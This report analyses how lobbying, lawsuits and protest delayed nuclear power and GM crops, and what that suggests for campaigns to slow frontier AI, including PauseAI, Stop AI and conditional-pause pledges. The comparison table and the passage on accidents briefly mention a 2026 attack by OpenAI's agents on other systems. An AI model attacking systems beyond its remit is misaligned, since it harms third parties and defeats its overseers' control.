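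More recent work also finds that lobbying has a limited effect on votes. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) examined lobbying of Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. Conservative groups tended to lobby legislators from conservative districts, and the study estimates that lobbying moved legislators modestly towards what their own voters wanted. But it uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so it may miss groups that lobby without donating, as many AI safety groups do.

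### How lobbying changed the odds of a climate bill

In 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits, but the bill failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) estimated how this lobbying affected the bill's chances.

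Their method, which emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* outlines, has four steps:

1. Find the bill's odds over time. People were betting on its passage in a prediction market, and the price of a bet shows how likely they thought it was.
2. Compare the odds with share prices. Suppose the odds rise by 10 points and a company's shares fall by 0.3% relative to the market. Investors then seem to expect the bill to cost the company about 3% of its value.
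3. Match each company's expected gain or loss with what it spent on lobbying.
4. Use a game-theoretic model, in which companies decide how much to spend given what they have at stake, to calculate how the spending changed the bill's odds.

Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Overall, lobbying cut the bill's chance of enactment by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to UC Santa Barbara. Meng and Rode estimate that this reduction caused $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that failure to pass the bill would cause about $460 billion in damage.

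The 55% is the most doubtful figure, because nobody could observe the bill's odds without lobbying. It depends on the model and on bettors judging the odds well. The method also needs share prices, so it can't measure lobbying by environmental groups. Even if these estimates are right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing if no company had lobbied.

Meng and Rode suggest that lawmakers could have improved the bill's odds of passing by choosing carefully which companies got free permits. emLab also reports that each extra million dollars of lobbying bought less influence than the one before. An AI bill could similarly try to reduce its strongest opponents' losses, for instance by applying the same limits to foreign rivals that sell in the same country.

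### Who defends existing law on AI

Opponents of a bill have an advantage because they can concentrate on the one stage where they have the most influence, while supporters need the bill to pass every stage. Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, such as a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and the president's signature, with an independent 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises this to about 41%, but an opponent who blocks one stage reduces it to zero.

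In the United States this mostly favours AI companies, since a moratorium would need a new law. AI also keeps advancing while Congress does nothing, so delay hurts supporters of a slowdown more than it would hurt people trying to change, say, a tax rule.

The positions reverse when companies ask Congress to override state AI laws. The companies have to get a bill through every stage, while campaigners need to stop it only once. Campaigners can also use the findings from the experiments on constituents' messages if enough voters care about keeping their state's law. A company can reduce the campaigners' advantage by getting the override attached to a large spending or defence bill that legislators are reluctant to reject. It may prefer to ask a court or the president instead.

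But defending a state law that only requires developers to publish safety plans would do little to slow AI. The advantage helps campaigners more where development needs approval, such as a permit for a data centre.

### Inside and outside tactics in Europe

European research suggests that defenders of existing law do not always have the advantage. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business groups got what they wanted less often than citizen groups, mainly because they were defending existing policy against a Commission and a European Parliament that wanted more regulation. Business groups did better on issues that attracted less conflict.

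The difference from Washington probably comes from who sets the agenda. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, and most of its proposals eventually pass in some form, while most bills in Congress die without a vote. This helped safety advocates when the Commission proposed the AI Act, but it hurts them when the Commission proposes to weaken the Act.

Dür and Gemma Mateo surveyed interest groups in five European countries for *Gaining Access or Going Public?* (2013). Business associations, especially rich ones, tended to approach officials directly, while citizen groups relied more on mobilising the public. This makes success rates hard to compare. Groups may go public because officials won't listen, which would make outside campaigns look less effective, or only when the public already agrees, which would make them look more effective. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state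 senator, compared the two approaches in American politics and found that contacts from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect while campaign contributions had no significant effect, though his comparison may have the same problem.

Dür and Mateo also studied a clear victory for outsiders, the defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Business groups had lobbied for the treaty, which critics feared would lead to policing of the internet. It attracted little public attention until early 2012, when tens of thousands protested in European cities. That July, the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. Dür and Mateo argue that citizen groups won by making the treaty a public issue, which made legislators worry about supporting it.

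The protesters had an advantage because they only needed the Parliament to refuse its consent, without which the treaty couldn't take effect in the EU. A similar campaign might defeat a bill that overrides state AI laws. Passing a law that slows frontier AI would also require defining which models it covers, finding sponsors and negotiating amendments, which is mostly insiders' work.

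## How nuclear power and genetic engineering were delayed

Opponents of nuclear power and genetic engineering delayed reactors and crops, in some places by years. Their campaigns are the closest precedents for trying to slow frontier AI, because most of the evidence so far is about votes and opinions rather than what an industry builds.

### What historical cases can show

A historian can follow a campaign from its first meeting to a cancelled project, a much longer period than any experiment covers. One well-documented case is enough to show that a delay is possible, and often how it happened. Case studies are much less useful for estimating how often campaigns succeed, because researchers tend to pick cases with striking outcomes. Suppose campaigners opposed 20 technologies, 16 of which needed a government licence, and delayed only four, all of them licensed. The campaigners failed against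 three-quarters of the licensed technologies, but a researcher who studied only the four delays would miss those failures and could overestimate how much licensing helps campaigners.

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb finds this kind of bias in research on nuclear power. Almost all earlier comparisons covered four countries or fewer, and most drew them from France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Countries with milder conflicts, such as Norway and Ireland, got little attention.

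Causes that act together are also hard to separate. A utility that cancels a reactor may have faced ten years of lawsuits, a recession and rising interest rates, and even its managers may not know which was decisive.

### The American dispute over nuclear power

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A single congressional committee oversaw the agency, and officials, utilities and reactor makers broadly wanted the same things. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly, and it depended on a good public image. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, said that nuclear power looked "like Mr. Clean" compared with coal.

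*The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later replaced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as regulator, describes a series of disputes in the late 1960s that first damaged nuclear power's image. Critics complained that power plants were harming fish by returning hot water to rivers. The AEC replied that it had authority only over radiation, which was legally correct but made it look indifferent. Then John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, estimated that its radiation limits would allow 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most specialists thought the real risk was far smaller, but in 1971 the AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100.

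Utilities resisted paying for cooling towers to deal with the hot water from their reactors, but gave in when they found that lawsuits, delays and lost goodwill cost more. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost had risen above the concession cost. By 1971, most new plants on inland waters included towers or ponds, which protected the fish and let the utilities keep building reactors.

Opponents also turned to the courts, which were outside the policy monopoly. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC applied it narrowly. Its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if someone raised them, and would rely on other agencies' assessments. Environmentalists sued over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating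 Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit held that courts could make agencies follow the Act's procedures, and called the AEC's reading of the law "crabbed". The AEC now had to assess the full environmental impact of each plant itself, including plants it had already partly approved.

The AEC could have appealed, but its new chairman, James Schlesinger, wanted to repair the agency's reputation. He told industry executives that October not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles.

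The ruling's effect on licensing was large but brief. Davis (2019) reports in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* that at the start of 1972, applications for 97 reactors were waiting and the AEC had issued no construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year. Davis blames the ruling for a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972. But that halt must have begun around December 1970, so the July 1971 ruling can explain at most ten months of it. Engineers had expected environmental reviews to add two years to each project, but the AEC soon cut the average review to less than ten months. By the end of 1973, the United States had 199 reactors operable, under construction or under contract.

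Opponents of nuclear power also took their case to federal hearings, Congress and state government. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident lasted 135 days and revealed disagreements among the agency's own experts. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC and separate regulation from promotion. Two years later, California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983.

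### Protest, money and Three Mile Island

By the late 1970s it took 10 to 11 years to plan and build an American reactor, up from 6 or 7 a decade earlier. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, divided the delays by cause. Weak demand for electricity and difficulty raising money together delayed the average project by more than a year. Safety and environmental questions at the regulator typically added about six months, and public participation about six more.

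Only about a third of the total delay came from causes that new legislation could address, such as changing rules, duplicate reviews and public participation. So even if opponents were responsible for every new rule, they caused no more than about a third of the delay, unless they also deterred lenders. Ehrlich thought the financing problems came more from utilities' general shortage of capital. However, the study covered reactors that had received permits or were under construction, so it would have missed any project that opposition stopped at the start.

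Delay alone did not make nuclear power unaffordable. Ehrlich estimated that an extra 18 months raised the cost of a reactor's electricity by about 7%. Kolb cites a German estimate of a much larger increase, in which nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour but would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. The estimates are hard to reconcile unless the safety changes raised German costs more than the delays did.

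Utilities were losing interest in nuclear power before the worst American nuclear accident. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, as growth in electricity use slowed after the 1973 oil crisis. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) reverses the usual explanation, arguing that the industry's decline came first and that efforts to defend it politically provoked the protest movement. This fits the timing of mass protests such as the 1977 occupation of the Seabrook site in New Hampshire, where police arrested about 1,400 people. It doesn't fit the timing of the lawsuits, since the Calvert Cliffs ruling came two years before orders peaked.

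The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 therefore can't explain why orders collapsed. But it led to stricter safety measures and closer oversight from the NRC, which made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to complete. One new rule required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Opponents had failed to stop the Seabrook reactor by occupying the site, but this rule helped delay it for years because Massachusetts, just across the border, refused to take part in the planning. Builders finished the reactor in 1986, but it didn't enter commercial service until 1990, by which time the lead company had gone bankrupt.

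An accident alone wasn't enough, however. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island.

### Comparing countries

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) asked why similar anti-nuclear movements had different results in four democracies. He attributes the differences to a combination of how easily new groups can influence policy and how well the government can carry out the policies it chooses.

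| | Government can carry out policy easily | Opponents can obstruct policy |
|---|---|---|
| New groups can influence policy | Sweden | United States |
| New groups have little influence | France | West Germany |

Swedish opponents of nuclear power worked through political parties and secured a referendum in 1980, after which parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing every reactor. But Sweden first completed all 12 reactors in its programme, and ten were still running in 2010.

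Protest was as widespread in France as in neighbouring countries, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, but opponents had few ways to influence or obstruct the government. Between 1975 and 1981 they sued over more than 14 planned plants, and judges dismissed or rejected nearly every case. At least 40,000 people demonstrated at Malville in 1977, but the protest turned violent and the government kept building.

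West German opponents also struggled to change national policy, but they could obstruct it through the courts. In 1977 judges suspended construction at four sites. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France as well as in West Germany and the United States. But French judges could consider little beyond whether officials had followed the licensing procedure, while German judges could examine safety.

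Even German opponents rarely won outright. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Lawsuits worked by delaying construction and making officials cautious. Kolb describes German officials trying to make permits "court-proof" by considering every safety objection opponents might raise, which made approval much slower. Meanwhile, electricity demand fell short of forecasts, and utilities cancelled many delayed reactors because they no longer needed them.

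Kitschelt considered another explanation, that countries with weak energy industries protect nuclear power more firmly. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which had weak energy industries and still retreated from their nuclear plans.

Kolb tested these ideas on 18 countries by calculating the share of intended reactors that each had abandoned or shut down before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. This share correlated significantly with public hostility to nuclear power and splits among politicians, but not with the strength of the movement or the openness of institutions. Opponents were also especially successful in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had not yet introduced nuclear power and had little to lose by dropping their plans. When Kolb left out these four countries, open institutions were associated with larger cuts, as Kitschelt's theory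 predicts.

These correlations come from a small sample in which several of the factors occur together. Kolb's measure also does not reliably separate the reactors that opponents stopped from those that utilities dropped for lack of demand. Luck also affected outcomes. Austria had already built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf when its government held a referendum in 1978 that it expected to win. Voters rejected nuclear power by 50.47% to 49.53%, and the plant never opened. But *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* supports the broader finding about protest, concluding that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protests were enough to change policy.

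### The lawsuit over engineered bacteria

The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) explained that the Calvert Cliffs ruling would affect every federal agency, not only the AEC. Twelve years later, opponents of genetic engineering used the same Act against the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw federally funded genetic research.

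Two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered a common bacterium by removing a gene that helps frost form on leaves. They wanted to test whether spraying potato plants with the altered bacteria would protect them from frost. The NIH approved the experiment in June 1983. That September, the Foundation on Economic Trends, a small group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several allies. They argued mainly that the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental risks, which they could do without proving that the bacteria were dangerous.

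In May 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the Berkeley experiment and barred the NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms. The appeals court agreed that the NIH had not adequately considered whether it needed a full environmental impact statement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge Wright, who had written the Calvert Cliffs opinion, also wrote this one. The court kept the ban on the experiment but lifted the wider ban on NIH approvals.

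| Date | Event | Months since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1983 | NIH approves the Berkeley experiment | 0 |
| September 1983 | Foundation on Economic Trends sues | 3 |
| 16 May 1984 | Judge Sirica grants the injunction | 11 |
| 27 February 1985 | Appeals court narrows the injunction | 21 |
| 24 April 1987 | First authorised field release of the bacteria | 47 |

The bacteria therefore reached a field almost four years after the NIH's approval, and just under three years after the injunction. The lawsuit caused only part of this delay. By 1985 companies also needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Advanced Genetic Sciences, which eventually ran the first field test, got its permit that November. The foundation sued again and lost, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records. But the EPA suspended the permit after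 learning that the company had already tested the bacteria on trees on its roof without permission. Monterey County also blocked the field test that the company had planned there.

In May 1986, after the appeals court had lifted the wider ban, the company Agracetus planted genetically engineered tobacco in a Wisconsin field, 11 months before the first authorised field release of the frost bacteria. The lawsuit therefore did not hold up the whole industry for four years.

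### Europe's halt on new GM crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops arrived in European shops in 1996, at a bad time for public trust. That March, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved GM crops, but press coverage became more hostile, and between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

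Activists blocked ships carrying GM crops, tore up trial plots and lobbied supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a British supermarket chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and other large European chains had followed by spring 1999. The change cost the supermarkets little because they could still buy ordinary soya and maize, and their customers saw little benefit in the GM versions.

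Several national governments also banned GM crops that the EU had already approved, and in June 1999 five said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Approving a crop required 62 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers. The five governments (France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg) held 30, so the others could not reach 62. The European Commission could approve crops itself when governments deadlocked, but it stopped doing so. As a result, the EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

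Trade law affected both the rules that followed and the end of the halt. Differing national bans disrupted the EU's single market, so companies had a reason to accept strict common rules on labelling and tracing GM food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it didn't decide whether GM crops were safe, and the EU had already resumed approvals. The halt still greatly reduced GM farming in Europe, though it didn't stop its growth elsewhere. By 2018, European farmers were growing about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

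American activists used many of the same methods but achieved less. Farmers had adopted GM crops before most shoppers heard about them, and by 1999 GM varieties made up about half of the soya crop. American regulators did not require labels, so customers couldn't easily avoid GM food. No group of states could block a federal approval the way the five European governments had blocked EU approvals, and the United States had not had a scandal like mad cow disease.

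The campaign had more success in the United States when large buyers wanted to avoid GM crops. Monsanto, the biggest GM seed company, stopped selling GM potatoes in 2001 after McDonald's and other companies rejected them. It shelved GM wheat in 2004, when North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

### Harrison's comparison with AI

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, compared the European campaign with calls to pause AI, drawing on the historical literature and a survey of six historians. Harrison concluded from the European case that small protests can help to defeat rich companies and that public opinion can change within a few years. However, the GM campaigners had allies in government, including Green parties, while it was unclear in 2023 whether any policymaker supported an AI pause. Harrison considered this the main obstacle to a pause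 in the near term.

Harrison also doubted that consumer campaigns could stop AI development, because people use AI for many purposes, often for free, and OpenAI was willing to lose $540 million in 2022 to build its products. The point about losses is weaker for a company about to go public, which has to worry about what investors think of its sales.

Sabotage may have helped the campaign against GM crops. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and Harrison attributes part of the decline to activists who destroyed trial crops, which raised the cost of guarding trials. But companies also had less reason to test crops that the EU was refusing to approve. Harrison nevertheless advises AI campaigners against sabotaging chip supplies, because it could alienate potential supporters and provoke a harsh government response.

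The comparison has the selection problem described earlier, because Harrison chose a campaign that had succeeded. A campaign can also delay a technology without being right about the danger. Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are as safe as conventional ones.

### Features that make delay easier

The table compares these cases on six features that could help or hinder opponents.

| Feature | American reactors | Engineered bacteria | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
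|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sites | Power plants | Test fields | Trial fields and supermarkets | Data centres |
| Licensing step | Permits to build and to operate | Approval for each release | EU approval for each crop | No US federal licence to train a model |
| Substitutes for buyers | Coal power | Other frost protection | Conventional crops | Existing models and rivals' models |
| Triggering accident | Three Mile Island, after orders had collapsed | None | Mad cow disease, which was unrelated | The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents |
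| Few developers | Four reactor makers, but dozens of utilities | A university and a company | A few large seed companies | A few companies |
| Military value | Some, through links to weapons programmes | Little | Little | High |

AI companies don't need a federal licence to train a model, and this is probably the biggest obstacle for campaigners. In *Calvert Cliffs* and *Heckler*, a federal agency had to give permission, so opponents could win time by showing that it had skipped a required step. The National Environmental Policy Act applies to federal agencies, so opponents have no decision to challenge under the Act when a company trains a model without needing an agency's permission. They may still be able to challenge a federal permit for a data centre, if it needs one. GM crops also needed approval in Europe, so they stayed off the market while governments argued, whereas a deadlock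 in Congress leaves AI companies free to continue.

If AI did need a licence, even a six-month delay could matter. Six months was a small part of a reactor's ten-year schedule, but it is a long time for an AI company that releases several models a year. Waiting might still cost a developer less than it cost a utility, because less money is tied up in one training run than in an unfinished reactor.

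A visible site helps opponents only if the work done there is hard to move. A utility couldn't serve New Hampshire from a reactor in Japan, but an AI company can often serve customers from a data centre in another state or country. Blocking a site is therefore more likely to delay AI when suitable sites, electricity and chips are scarce everywhere.

Substitutes can make a halt easier to accept. AI users could keep using the models they already have, much as European shoppers kept buying ordinary soya. But if only one company stops, its customers can switch to a rival's newer model.

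An accident would probably help campaigners most if they were already organised. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* argues that shocking events mainly amplify existing movements, and says that AI had not yet had one. It was published before OpenAI's agents attacked other systems in 2026. That attack helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress, but it isn't clear whether the attack changed public opinion as mad cow disease did in Europe. The mad cow example also suggests that the event needn't involve the technology itself.

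Having few developers makes it easier to name defendants and negotiate a joint slowdown. It also means each developer can afford good lawyers and lobbyists, as Monsanto could.

Military value may be the hardest feature to judge from these cases. Kolb reports that earlier research comparing countries could not establish that links between civil and military nuclear programmes affected the outcome. But a power reactor has little direct use in war, while an AI model used in offices can also be used by an army. In 2018 Google employees persuaded the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

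## Protests against AI companies since 2023

Protests calling for a halt to frontier AI began in 2023. The largest so far have drawn hundreds of people, or perhaps a thousand, while the Tea Party rallies of April 2009 drew at least 440,000 in a day. Several groups now organize the AI protests, and they disagree about methods and about which harms of AI matter most.

### The groups and how they work

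Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI keeps within the law. It started with a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now marches and lobbies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US as a separate organisation, vets volunteers and controls the group's message closely so that people don't associate it with extremists.

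Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a split within PauseAI over civil disobedience. Both wanted to use it, and Elmore says she kicked them out. Reichstadter later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 he was held in the county jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's defence team made national headlines by serving a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

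Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, organises Stop the AI Race. The group marches peacefully past AI companies' offices in San Francisco, and its only demand is that executives promise to pause if all their rivals do.

Pull the Plug, a British group, is more concerned with harms that AI already causes. Its *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight. Regulation and oversight would not necessarily slow frontier AI, but the group has marched with PauseAI.

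The newest organisation is Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August 2026. On 20 October it led a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement (a climate group), National Nurses United, Stop the AI Race and Public Citizen, which sued the leading AI companies three weeks later. The slogan, "Freeze AI Now", recalls the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. This fits Tilly's theory that new movements borrow from old ones. Irreplaceable says that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" after a million people rallied in New York in 1982, but that sequence does not show that the rally caused the change in policy.

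### How many people came

Counts of the same march often differ. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people had marched in London on 28 February 2026, while Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gives an organisers' figure of up to 500. For the San Francisco march of 21 March, Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. The only available count for the July march comes from a participant, the writer Robin Sloan, who estimated the "low hundreds" in an admiring account of the day, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026).

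The biggest protest was probably PauseAI's march to Downing Street on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, puts it in the hundreds. A crowd of 900 would fit both. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led the March Against the Machines along a similar route. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports a turnout of hundreds for the newspaper Socialist Worker, which sympathised with the marchers and had little reason to undercount them.

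The table lists the main actions. A dash marks a missing count.

| Date | Action | Organisers' count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, Google DeepMind, London | 2 | – |
| September 2025 | Hunger strike, Google DeepMind, London | – | Michael Trazzi fasted for a week |
| 2025 | Hunger strike, Anthropic, San Francisco | – | Guido Reichstadter |
| 28 February 2026 | March past OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | More than 300, or up to 500 | Platformer: hundreds |
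| 3 March 2026 | Protest over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, San Francisco | – | Platformer: about three dozen |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | – | Campbell: dozens; Transformer: a few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | – | Sloan: low hundreds |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout, 50 American cities and campuses | – | KQED: about two dozen in San Francisco |
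| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march, London | – | Mills: around 1,000; Haberler: hundreds |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | – | Murden and Mills: hundreds |

Mills gives the figure of 1,000 alongside PauseAI's description of the march as its largest, so the number may also come from PauseAI. The San Francisco count is weak evidence of the size of the walkout elsewhere. If every site had drawn 24 people, the total would have been about 1,200, but a few large campuses could have made it much higher.

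Campaigners disagree about how to attract bigger crowds. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk of extinction won't get hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Message tests in surveys support his view, but turnout at the marches so far does not. PauseAI, which talks a great deal about extinction, drew at least as many people in November as the March Against the Machines did in December, although the December march had a wider range of causes and included 35 data-centre opponents who came by coach from north Devon. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew a much bigger crowd in July than the walkout did in October, though the July march was on a Saturday and the walkout on a Tuesday.

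These are only a few protests, and a broad coalition might be more useful in elections than on a march. But Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will end up dropping extinction risk, and that a badly run movement could damage the expert credibility that safety advocates already have.

### Violence and its effect on the movement

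Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He was reportedly carrying a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses.

It was the second alarm at OpenAI in five months. In November 2025, the company had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April.

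Moreno-Gama had posted on the public online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages over two years and that none explicitly called for violence, though in December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI also said it had removed both its founders in 2025. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five current leaders, argued that nonviolent protest had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

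One critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, said that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such attacks on the existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can itself lead to extremism. Both accounts are plausible, and a single attacker's case is not enough to show which is right.

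The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the attack affected moderate groups. It took up some of PauseAI US's time and attention, since Elmore had to answer questions about the suspect while she was preparing a demonstration and meetings on Capitol Hill. Stop the AI Race's July crowd was no smaller than its March one, so the attack doesn't seem to have deterred people who were already willing to march. The crowd sizes don't show how legislators, donors or the wider public reacted. Some people cheered the attack on social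 media, but people who post such comments aren't a representative sample.

Experiments on radical flanks are little help here, because most of the public probably couldn't tell PauseAI from Stop AI. To measure the effect of a future attack, researchers would need a survey taken just before it, and only regular polling about the groups could provide one.

### A promise to pause if everyone else does

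Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". PauseAI made a similar demand of chief executives in February 2026. Sloan said he joined the July march because of this demand, which he admired for being specific and possible to meet.

The demand is also easy to meet, at least at first. If there were eight major laboratories and seven made the promise, none of them would have to stop work until the eighth agreed. In Luders's model, the concession cost is close to zero until the last laboratory joins, so even light pressure might be enough to win the first few promises. If all eight did pause, no rival would be left to offset the slowdown.

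The same condition makes the promises weak. Promises from only seven of the eight companies would slow nothing, and some of the companies are in China, where marchers in London and San Francisco have little influence. Even eight promises might not be enough, because if each company will pause only once the others have paused, they can all keep their word without pausing. They would need an agreed start date and a way to check on each other. Trazzi seems to accept that the promise is only a first step, since he told Campbell that a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it.

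Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to agreeing to a pause. According to Stop the AI Race, he said at the Davos summit in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. PauseAI describes this as support in principle. However, both groups like to report progress, and his reported openness does not commit him to a pause.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Stop the AI Race says that Amodei told the same summit he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race, but that in February his company dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. Sloan quotes a later post in which the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI's effects, says it expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is nearly what the marchers want, but it is worded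 as an expectation rather than a commitment, and it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. Amodei opposes a pause, though he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His view and the institute's are compatible if he doubts that anyone will build the verification systems.

Altman has talked about slowing down but has not promised a pause. In July he said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down. Stop the AI Race also points to OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work). That commitment differs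 from a pause because it would let the leading laboratory continue.

Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by posting "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He endorsed the argument but didn't commit his company to anything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't appear to have answered the demand directly, but he is probably the least sympathetic of the five. In July he complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

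### What changed after the protests

Hassabis's favourable remark about a conditional pause at Davos is the best candidate for a concession to protesters. Stop the AI Race says such a pause was its main demand at DeepMind in September 2025, four months earlier. But the timing is the only evidence that the protest influenced him. Hassabis had signed a public statement about the severe risks of AI long before the hunger strike, and might have given the same answer to any interviewer.

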